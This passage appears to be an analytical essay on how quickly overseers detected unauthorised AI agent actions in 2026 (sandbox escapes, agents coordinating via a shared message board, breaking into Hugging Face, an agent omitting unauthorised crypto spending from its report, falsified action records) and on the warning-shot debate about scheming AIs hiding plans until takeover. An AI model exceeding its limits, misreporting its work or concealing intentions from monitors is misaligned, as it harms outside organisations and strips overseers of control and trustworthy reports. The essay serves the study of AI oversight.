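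The group tried to break into about 30 targets around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the attempts succeeded. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions in each attack.

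The attackers presented parts of the job as routine security work, so a reviewer who read one request could have found it reasonable. A reviewer would have the same difficulty with Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, and that at its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. A person couldn't have worked at that speed, so the automation that saved the attackers work also made the campaign easier to spot. A slower campaign spread over more accounts might have lasted longer.

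After detecting the activity, Anthropic spent about ten days investigating its extent. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Banning an account stops further theft through it but does not recover data already copied. Anthropic published its report on 13 November, roughly two months after the first detection. It gave no start date for the campaign, so the full detection lag is unknown, but it was long enough for some of the break-ins to succeed.

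Anthropic had chosen to look for misuse of its models, and it credits a dedicated threat intelligence team with catching this campaign. The organisations under attack could also have noticed. Those in banking or government often have legal duties to protect their networks, but smaller organisations may have neither the duty nor the staff. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. Its account also describes a campaign that was caught, so readers can't tell from it how many others got through.

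People directed this campaign, so it is weaker evidence about an AI pursuing its own plans, and espionage is far less harmful than a catastrophe. But it does show that a serious attack can happen without anyone ordering materials, renting a laboratory or moving large sums of money. Anthropic could see the requests because the attackers used a model that runs on its service. If they had run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own machines, no AI company would have seen the requests, and the targets would have had to detect the attack themselves.

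## Who noticed the unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026, and how soon

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. Any competent overseer would find such a break-in alarming, so these cases test whether overseers notice conspicuous steps. They are a better test than the 2025 espionage campaign, which people directed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

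In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment with no internet access. Some got online anyway and guessed that Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, might hold material related to their tasks. They broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI used internally and didn't intend to release.

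OpenAI described the attack in a technical report on 26 August. Agents ran commands on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines less than 13 hours after running commands on the first worker. The harm to customers seems to have been small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that the company found agents had opened only five customer datasets. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 30 July that the agents had also got into four other public services.

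Hugging Face noticed first. It cut the agents off on 13 July, about two and a half days after the intrusion began, and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents that were separately attacking OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's service. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI therefore discovered its role about nine days after the first theft of Hugging Face data, and twelve days after the agents got online. It announced its role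 on 21 July.

### The alerts that came earlier

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some and failed to act on others. Most of them involved an internal software store, a service that supplied agents with approved software packages:

- **12 May:** An agent left a message in the store asking other agents for a file. Others soon found such notes and began replying.
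- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using the messages and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** The store had crashed under heavy use by agents. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, which they had first done nine days earlier. Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw.
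- **7 July:** OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were online again.

OpenAI staff saw part of the problem around 26 May, on 27 June and on 5 July. On 27 June, less than a day after the agents had taken control of the store, staff understood roughly what the agents were doing. In July, OpenAI repaired the security flaw but failed to deal with the agents' habit of cooperating, because the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the messages or realise why they mattered.

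The setting probably made the activity look less alarming, because network scanning that would be an obvious warning sign in an ordinary office can look like part of a hacking test. The Institute for Security and Technology had described a similar problem in February, when one of its researchers said in its *Q&A* (2026) that people often dismissed worrying behaviour in production systems as "glitches".

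### How 1,200 agents could exchange 70,000 messages

Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

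Agents needed the store for their normal work, so using it was not suspicious in itself. The store didn't keep different users' activity separate, so one agent could notice others. The first message on the main board appeared on 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.

Anyone who looked in the right place would have found the messages easily. METR examined an area of the store with about 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million belonged to the agents' messages and files. It roughly estimated that less than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use. The agents also described their actions openly in their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

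But OpenAI wasn't reading that reasoning as it happened. It had focused its monitoring of chains of thought on employees' use of coding agents, and much less on research tests. It had also switched off the safeguards that customers' models run with, to measure what the models could do without them.

Even a person who had found the messages would have struggled to keep up, because reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each takes about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. METR used AI agents for most of its analysis, with about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. It found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of them reviewed an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, but its review did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

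OpenAI could have narrowed the search by watching the hardest tasks. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some of those were impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Watching only the runs on unsolved tasks would therefore have revealed much more of the unauthorised activity than sampling runs at random.

OpenAI didn't stop the exchange while the attack was happening. Many of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. On 20 July, twelve days after the first message on the main board, OpenAI's responders closed 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages.

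Most of this chronology depends on OpenAI's own account. METR confirmed much of what the agents did between 8 and 13 July, but its agreement with the company did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Hugging Face's separate reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, supports the dates of the attack.

### A drift that showed up only afterwards

The agents' behaviour had also changed gradually during training. When OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from earlier training runs, it found that cheating had increased. In one run, agents tried more often to access off-limits parts of their environment. Training rewarded some of these attempts because they helped agents complete their tasks.

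During the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. An overseer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed the increase. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a harmful tendency can build up unnoticed, although some of the individual acts were blatant, and a careful reviewer would probably have rejected them.

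OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI reached this conclusion after it knew what to look for, and METR didn't check the claim. In June, an alert reached staff but the run continued.

OpenAI has therefore also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

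### Agents that outsiders found

In June, moderators of DseWiki, a German site that anyone can edit, were deleting pages made by AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that researchers had since found more than 15,000 edits by agents, and that the agents had used the pages to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When moderators deleted pages, at least one agent tried to help the others continue.

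The moderators could remove pages but couldn't stop the agents. The activity ended abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI's web addresses visited the wiki. OpenAI may therefore have known about the wiki before the researchers made it public.

Two days later, Fortune (2026) described more traces that outside researchers had found. Between May and July, agents had made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. They had also requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times and left one person's access key in a public log. The Vanderbilt traffic was large enough to stand out in the site's statistics. The wiki edits, spread over months, were much easier to miss, and nobody reported them publicly until about two months after the last one.

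Agents also gained unauthorised access to the systems of government and international bodies. In June, an agent got past the controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reported in September that the agent had opened non-public files, which did not appear to include patient records.

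Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, reported on 28 September that the scanning continued for three months and intensified. That averages about 175 scans a day, which would be easy to overlook on a busy public website. The scans are still only alleged, so they are weaker evidence than the cases OpenAI has confirmed.

### Agents that developers found

Anthropic identified three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic disclosed all three at the end of July. According to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026), a setup mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet.

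TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* distinguishes incidents like this from the July attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot". In some cases, agents broke through the barriers around a test. In others, the barriers had gaps and the models had been told that everything they could reach was simulated. An overseer who shares that false belief can watch an agent attack a real company without recognising the harm, and think that the test is going well.

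In March, an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an employee followed the advice, which exposed large amounts of company data for more than two hours to engineers who weren't supposed to see it. Meta treated this as its second-highest level of incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data.

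Of these cases, Meta's comes closest to harm caused by an output that looks acceptable. The employee who made the damaging change presumably thought the agent's advice was sound. A reviewer could have objected that the agent had no permission to post, but someone checking only the advice would have needed enough technical knowledge to spot the mistake.

In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI on 16 November, California's attorney general alleges that an agent escaped its closed environment during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for about two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. If this is right, OpenAI's detection was much faster than in July, but the company still took about an hour longer to stop the run than its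 new target allows. No court has tested the allegations.

In October, an OpenAI research agent spent cryptocurrency from a test wallet without permission and left the spending out of its report, according to *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026). An overseer could have noticed the spending by checking the wallet's balance, but not by reading the agent's report. The electricity utility's managers would likewise be safer if they read the bank's records as well as the AI's summary of them.

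### Agents run by unknown people

Some targets can notice an attack without knowing who runs the agent. In September, Spain's data protection authority said it had been notified for the first time of a data breach blamed on an AI agent acting by itself. The agent logged in to a company's network, found a flaw, altered personal data and gained access to invoices. The authority warned that this information came from the company and needed further analysis.

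In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity had blocked an autonomous agent looking for its cloud credentials, and that related attacks had obtained credentials from two other companies. Perplexity was the only one of the three to stop the attack, although other targets may have done so without disclosing it.

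These two cases show that potential victims can provide some oversight of an agent even if its operator doesn't. They are weaker evidence of how well developers watch their own systems, because whoever ran the agents may have wanted them to attack.

### How long detection took

The lags ranged from minutes to months:

| What happened | When | Who noticed first | Detection lag | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
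| Unrequested advice from a Meta agent led to a data exposure | March | Meta | Exposure lasted over two hours | March |
| Claude models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic | At most about four months | End of July |
| OpenAI agents began leaving each other messages | 12 May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | About two weeks | August |
| OpenAI agents edited a chemistry wiki | May to July | Outside researchers | At most about two to four months | 9 September |
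| OpenAI-linked agents edited DseWiki | By June | The wiki's moderators | Unclear for OpenAI | 7 September |
| An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files | June | Unclear | At most about four months | September |
| OpenAI agents took control of the company's software store | 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Under a day to the first alert, nine days to finding the takeover | August |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | At most two and a half days for Hugging Face, about nine for OpenAI | 16 July |
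| OpenAI agents attacked the company's own cloud systems | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Same day | August |
| An OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring | Minutes, plus two hours to stop the run | By 25 September |
| An unknown party's agent sought Perplexity's credentials | Reported in December | Perplexity | Perplexity blocked it | December |

The first ten cases involve a developer's own agents. In four of them, the developer seems to have noticed something wrong within a day. But eight of the ten involve OpenAI's agents, several of which were related models running in the same few months, so the cases aren't all independent. OpenAI may appear so often partly because it has searched its records more thoroughly than other companies, or because outsiders have looked harder for its agents.

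### Why the cases support both sides

These incidents give a lot of support to the view that catastrophes require conspicuous steps. The agents had to get online, obtain credentials and take control of machines. Each step left evidence, and the steps weren't very difficult to recognise. OpenAI later tested its automatic reviewer, which customers can use to check an agent's actions, on runs from the July attack. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

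Hugging Face noticed the intrusion even though the attackers were software agents working in large numbers. This fits Shlegeris's argument that people notice an AI gathering power unless it is reasoning about how to avoid being noticed. The July agents worked hard to fool the automated system that scored their tests, but OpenAI and METR found little sign that they were trying to fool people.

That also makes July a fairly easy test of oversight, but OpenAI still took nine days to find out what its agents had done. An AI trying to hide from its developers would presumably have been harder to catch. METR found falsified records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the examples it found were small, obvious experiments, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. These incidents therefore leave Bostrom's and Christiano's worries about hidden steps largely untested.

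How much the delay matters depends on how fast the harm happens. On 11 July, agents first extracted confidential information from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC and had posted working credentials to their message board by 05:04, 26 minutes later. Even with an alert at 04:38, an hour of notification and checking would have taken too long to stop that. But the agents had first got online more than three days earlier. Overseers would have had plenty of time if they had treated that as the cause for alarm, instead of waiting for an attack on another company.

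Hugging Face could also recover from the July attack by cutting off access, replacing credentials and rebuilding machines, although nobody could guarantee that the information the agents had copied would stay private. A nine-day lag would have been much more dangerous if the agents had been able to do something irreversible in under 13 hours.

OpenAI says its deployed products have more safeguards than these tests did. In its later experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. This lowers the risk for customers, but developers test their most capable models before release, often with safeguards off, so the models that most need oversight may have the least of it.

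These incidents give little evidence either way about the kind of harm Kulveit and colleagues describe, which builds up slowly. Investigators were looking for unauthorised actions, so they would have had no reason to record a series of sensible, authorised decisions that gradually made an organisation dependent on AI.

### Watching every run

The UK's AI Security Institute monitored 122 test runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or about 8% of the runs. Because it knew the total number of runs, it could also calculate how often agents stayed within their limits, which is impossible with only a list of incidents that people happened to discover.

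Watching every run also makes detection less dependent on luck. OpenAI learned of its role in the July attack because agents separately set off an alarm on OpenAI's own systems and because Hugging Face had kept good records. The institute examined what an agent had done without waiting for a victim to complain.

The 8% figure doesn't transfer directly to other tests, because the rate depends on the model, the task and what counts as unsanctioned. Watching 122 runs is much easier than watching the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in July. Reviewers at that scale would have to rely on AI, and METR's experience suggests that AI reviewers still need people to check their judgement.

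### Incidents that nobody has reported

The table omits undetected actions and some that developers have detected. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly reported only 27 by the time of the lawsuit. These incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denied systematically neglecting safety and said that all major developers face similar risks.

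The number of known cases has also grown as people have looked harder. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data and still considered the attack on Hugging Face the most severe case it had found. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search will find conspicuous attacks more easily than well-hidden ones.

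The lags in the table are probably shorter than the true average, too. Suppose one incident happens each month for a year, and half take a week to detect while the rest take a year. At the end of December, people would know about only the six quick cases and would conclude that detection takes a week, when the true average is about six months. Several of the cases from May to July didn't become public until September, and more may still emerge.

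Two independent searches could give a rough estimate of how many incidents remain unknown. If OpenAI's review found 60 incidents and outside researchers found 20, of which 15 were also on OpenAI's list, OpenAI would have found 75% of the outsiders' incidents. If it had also found about 75% of all incidents, the total would be about 80. The two groups would have found 65 between them, leaving about 15 unknown. The real number could be higher, because both groups are likely to find the same conspicuous cases and miss the same subtle ones.

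OpenAI has announced a pilot programme that gives four outside groups access to its internal systems, including experimental models and monitoring tools. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models are sabotaging work or hiding what they do. It can examine only the models and training periods agreed in advance, so someone else would have to find anything an agent did outside those periods.

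## Whether smaller visible failures would come first, and whether they would be acted on

OpenAI called the July attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot". People who worry about AI catastrophes disagree about whether a system that could cause one would give any such warning. They hold three positions, each of which leads to a different prediction.

If a catastrophe needs many conspicuous steps, AI systems should fail at it several times before one succeeds. Weaker systems would try first, overseers would catch them at some step, and people would learn what to look for. How many failures people see depends on how cautious the AI is. An AI that tries to seize power as soon as it has a 1% chance of success will fail 99 times in 100, but one that waits for a 95% chance will fail only one time in 20. Most warnings would therefore come from AI that is reckless or misjudges its own chances.

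Harm that builds up gradually gives no warning of this kind, because nobody attempts anything that could fail. The electricity utility never has a near miss, so its managers could only watch a trend, such as how long the staff could keep the power on without the AI. Kasirzadeh's disruptions are easier to see, but people might well treat each one as a separate problem.

If capable systems hide the decisive step, people would still see failures, but mostly clumsy ones by systems too weak to do much damage. Stronger systems would behave well until they could succeed. Frequent small failures are therefore consistent with all three positions, which differ on whether a system that could nearly cause a catastrophe would fail where people can see it.

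### The 2020 debate

In 2020, Kokotajlo asked which AI failures could serve as warning shots. He counted an event as a warning shot only if it changed the minds of half the people who were sceptical at the time. Christiano answered that COVID-19 would probably not meet that standard as a warning about pandemics that could end humanity. By a more ordinary standard, he expected plenty of warnings from AI, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening and manipulating their users, and AI soldiers deserting. He thought such failures would remain rare, but that some would make headlines and show most people that there was a serious problem.

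Kokotajlo thought there was only a narrow range of intelligence in which an AI could scare people but would fail at a takeover. Christiano asked whether he thought the same about humans, since very few people could take over a country but many could kill others or do something that frightened everyone who heard about it. Kokotajlo accepted the point and added that a series of smaller events could persuade sceptics as effectively as one large event and was much more likely.

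Later that year, Hubinger (2020) considered in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* how similar the world's advanced AIs would be. If they are very similar, the alignment of the first may largely determine the alignment of later ones. Hubinger expected that either all of them would then turn on people or none would, and he thought a coordinated attack would be less likely to fail. In the comments, Rohin Shah agreed that a sudden jump in AI ability would mean fewer warnings, but he thought similarity would make little difference to most kinds of warning without such a jump.

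Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a warning shot. Shah included research results, such as the well-known case of an AI that exploited a badly designed scoring system in a boat-racing game. Kokotajlo thought somebody would have to die or lose millions of dollars, because a warning shot is meant to alarm people when other evidence hasn't. Hubinger required a deployed model to cause obvious harm in the real world. He compared this to the difference between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and having Chernobyl as an example.

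Hubinger counts deception as a warning shot only if a deployed model acts against people's wishes while actively trying to avoid detection. He expected no such warning shot by default, because a model that wanted to take over the world could wait until it was able to.

### Shah's scale and the events of 2026

Kokotajlo suggested settling the argument with numbers. Shah responded by dividing warning shots into levels and estimating how likely each one was. The last column of this table adds the closest case among the 2026 incidents described earlier:

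| Level | Shah's examples | Shah's estimate | Closest case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, and people shrug it off | A robot hand moves in front of a ball so that it seems to be grasping it | Had already happened | Not needed |
| Minor, with some damage but mostly bad publicity and lost trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would disapprove | 95% | An OpenAI agent spent test cryptocurrency and left this out of its report |
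| Moderate, comparable to crimes | An AI embezzles from the company it runs, or operates a Ponzi scheme | 90% | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and copied private code |
| Major damage and huge news | An AI blows up an enemy building and hides the plan from its own users | 60% | None |
| Failed takeover of the world | AI tries to take over and people stop it | 20% | None |

For each level of damage, Shah assumed that AI systems capable of deliberately causing that much damage were already doing a significant amount of work, that nobody had solved the problem in practice, and that there was no sudden jump in AI ability. His 60% estimate for major damage applies only if these conditions hold. If there were a 50% chance of them ever holding for that level, his estimate would contribute about 30% to the overall chance of major damage.

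Shah considered a more obvious condition, counting only futures that end in an existential catastrophe. He avoided it because catastrophes are more likely when warnings don't come, so the estimates would be too low. He also excluded takeover attempts that other AIs had stopped, since by then people would already have lost meaningful control. He had little confidence in the 20%, which he chose mostly because he couldn't rule out a failed takeover.

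The 2026 incidents fit Shah's expectations for the lower levels, since a person who broke into Hugging Face and copied its code would have committed a crime. They are much weaker evidence about the upper levels. None caused major damage, but that counts against Shah only if AI systems capable of causing it were already doing a lot of work.

The events of 2026 also didn't contradict Hubinger's prediction about deception. The July agents mostly ran on an undeployed model and weren't mainly trying to fool people. The agent that left its spending out of its report may have been deceiving people, but it caused no obvious harm. So there was no warning shot for deception under his definition. But there would also have been none if capable models weren't deceiving anyone, so its absence gives his prediction little support.

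### When fixing small failures removes the larger warnings

Christiano argued that warnings might stop even if they start early. He saw perhaps a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems would be so united in wanting to take over that a failed takeover would be the only frightening sign. He thought it much more likely that developers would gradually eliminate other failures, leaving only those in which a treacherous AI bides its time.

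Suppose a company's AI systems cause 1,000 incidents a year. Of these, 990 are careless or impulsive, and ten are quiet preparations by a system that is waiting for a better chance. The company fixes everything it notices, and after a few years it reports no incidents, but the ten dangerous cases continue unnoticed. The other 990 showed people that AI could disobey them, but not that it could do so in this way. Christiano wrote that whether the early failures counted as a warning would depend on how much people were willing to generalise from them.

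OpenAI responded to the July attack with faster alerts and an automatic reviewer. It should use them, because they will probably make a similar attack less likely. But they work best against agents that act openly, so fewer alerts wouldn't show that agents had stopped misbehaving.

A developer that trains its model on every failure it finds loses its independent measure of whether the model has improved. It could partly avoid this by keeping some tests out of training and using them to check whether a fix also works on failures the model hasn't trained against. This helps less if the model can tell when it is being tested.

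AI systems probably can't hide all their abilities. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) points out that developers constantly train AI to produce impressive results, which works strongly against any system that conceals what it can do. People should therefore see one system do something slightly less impressive before another can develop a radically new technology. This argument doesn't extend to a system's goals, which it could hide even while showing all its abilities.

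Christiano also thinks researchers can study deliberate deception before it becomes catastrophic. For example, they already have simple models of how alignment fails. He thinks people can learn a lot from early failures but won't be forced to. He expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, and he agrees that there may be no "fire alarm" that produces a consensus about the danger.

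### A long road or a single critical attempt

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide AI development into two periods, Before and After. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. In the second, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could do both. They argue that researchers need methods that work in the second period but can test them only in the first.

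They illustrate this with a hypothetical in which somebody wants to make a co-worker called Bob dictator of a country. Little could be learned from trying him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob would have a reason to behave while the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job, but not once he commanded the army.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks this leaves out what would happen in between. In the discussion under Barak (2025), *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he describes many Bobs, each more capable than the last. They start as interns, become junior workers and then manage teams. One might become the real mayor of a town, and later ones might run a province. A surprise would require every Bob to hide its intentions perfectly, even while still failing at other tasks.

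Barak expects that if the world is heading for extinction, the harm AI causes will first grow roughly exponentially. He thinks people might explain these failures away, and wrote that they would then have "had many shots and missed them all".

In the same thread, a commenter objected that a system planning a takeover wouldn't reveal itself through earlier misconduct, because that would be an obviously dumb strategy. Barak replied that a model would need an unlikely combination of traits to stay silent. It would have to care only about taking over the world, identify with future models, and wait for one of them to act.

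The researcher Ryan Greenblatt described how AI systems could still give no visible warning before a takeover. Suppose systems above ability level X can reliably hide their plans, but a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. If the systems are broadly allied, those between X and Y will wait until some system reaches Y. Researchers can then study scheming only in systems below X, which may differ in important ways from those above it because they failed to hide their plans. Systems just below X would be more relevant, but researchers would fail to detect scheming in many of them. A method that seemed to remove the scheming might only have made a system slightly better at concealing it.

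Barak agreed that scheming and collusion are among the hardest problems to study, but thought research on current models would be useful, even if it showed the problem getting worse. Greenblatt thought researchers would probably be able to study such systems in advance. He was more worried that they would be in a hurry, or would have too few different systems to learn from.

How long a misaligned model waits to act may depend on whether it expects its successors to share its goals. Developers replace models often, so a model that expects successors with different goals has little to gain by waiting. It might attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success because it would have no chance later. If it expects its successors to be similar enough to share its goals, it can leave the takeover to them, so Hubinger's point about similarity matters even if AI improves smoothly. Greenblatt suggested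 that researchers could deliberately create scheming models without shared goals, which would be more likely to take risks and easier to study.

Even if the most capable system waits, companies will also use many badly trained and unreliable AIs, and one of those could attempt something that a better planner would postpone. That makes some warning more likely, but researchers can't learn much about what a good planner is doing from a bad planner's failed attempt.

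Yudkowsky has also argued against the view that gradual progress is enough. He imagines 24 things changing between the period when failures are survivable and the period when they aren't. Researchers see earlier versions of 12 and anticipate another six by looking for them, but the last six surprise them, and a third of their solutions fail. One reply was that these failures needn't be fatal if the solutions back each other up, since one working monitor could be enough to get a system shut down. Shlegeris questioned why so many things would change at once, and thought the transition was much less dangerous if the AI wasn't working against people.

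The incidents of 2026 can't settle this argument. Barak expects failures that grow over time, and the year had several. Yudkowsky and Soares expect clumsy failures from AI that is too weak to win, and the July agents, which discussed their plans openly on a message board, fit that too. Better evidence would come from comparing how systems behave when they think people are watching and when they think nobody is. If more capable models became better behaved only under observation, Greenblatt's scenario would look much more likely.

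### Disasters that people blame on something else

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Will there be warning shots?*, argue that any clear AI disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system than the kind the two of them fear, so people may learn the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the real danger was bad people using AI and that they needed to build better defences quickly. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, they might say that a smarter AI would have noticed.

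In its 2025 report on the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic asked why anyone should keep developing models that attackers could misuse, and answered that the same abilities make Claude crucial for cyber defence. This may well be correct, since defenders do need good tools. But the argument applies equally after every attack, so it can't be used to decide when attacks have become bad enough to stop development.

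The cause of a disaster may also stay unclear for weeks. One campaigner for a pause in AI development imagined an AI that manages intensive-care equipment and decides to let several thousand patients die to reduce costs and suffering. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital would report a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

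People are less likely to misread an event if the AI's developer admits responsibility, as OpenAI did in July. A pandemic would be much harder to trace. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus wouldn't necessarily show that somebody had used AI to design it. The company that ran the AI might have kept records of the conversations, but they would help investigators only if the company could connect them to the outbreak and was willing to hand them over.

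Overseers could also know that AI caused a failure without knowing why. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI development with the Apollo programme. After a cabin fire killed all three Apollo 1 astronauts in January 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause because they understood every component. They found a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line, and the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers are more like alchemists who see their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury is the poison. The developers retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

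OpenAI's findings from the July attack about the security flaw and the training rewards are more useful than anything the alchemists had. But nobody traced how the model's internal workings produced the decision to attack Hugging Face, the way NASA's engineers could trace a wire.

### Whether a warning would change anyone's mind

The pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks people who wait for warning shots are reasoning in a circle, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone who says a warning shot would convince them is saying they'll be convinced by whatever convinces them. Gwern was reacting to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which threatened users. It couldn't carry out its threats, so people found them funny and Microsoft treated them as a bug.

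After any near miss, one person can conclude that disaster was close and another that the danger was exaggerated. Investigators of plane crashes and factory explosions often find that people had ignored many warnings because they had grown used to faults that passed without serious consequences.

Gwern's charge applies well to Kokotajlo's original standard, which defined a warning shot by how many sceptics it persuaded. It doesn't apply to Hubinger's, which requires that a deployed model caused obvious harm, because people can check for harm without knowing whether anyone changed their mind. But a warning shot by Hubinger's standard could happen without anyone responding to it.

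Surveys suggest that sceptics would be hard to persuade. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study that asked sceptics to imagine AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. They would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%. But that multiplies the odds by about 2.5, which would take someone who started at 10% to about 22%. The same disaster could therefore seem decisive to one person and almost irrelevant to another, depending on what they believed beforehand.

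COVID-19 is the most common example of a wasted warning. Before the pandemic, some experts had worried that poor laboratory safety could cause one, especially in gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that such research had just killed millions of people should have been enough reason to ban the riskiest experiments. They found that gain-of-function research continued largely unrestricted around the world as of August 2025, and they thought political division might have made the problem harder to solve.

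COVID-19 lowered Christiano's expectations too. In 2019 he had put the odds at about 50-50 that humanity would rise to the challenge of a new problem with very high stakes. Kokotajlo was more hopeful in 2020, when he thought that if the disease killed millions, most people would see how badly society had handled it and support more spending on preparation. It went on to cause between 15 million and 35 million excess deaths, and governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic.

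The analogy has two weaknesses. Nobody has established that a laboratory caused the pandemic, so people who opposed a ban could reasonably say it proved nothing about laboratories. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge in a note that the US government seemed inclined by 2025 to stop funding gain-of-function research. COVID-19 is better evidence that governments respond slowly and incompletely than that they don't respond at all.

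A shock can also produce a strong response aimed at the wrong target. After terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, the US government also overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government were ready to propose one. By the same reasoning, it could just as easily lead to another policy that somebody had prepared.

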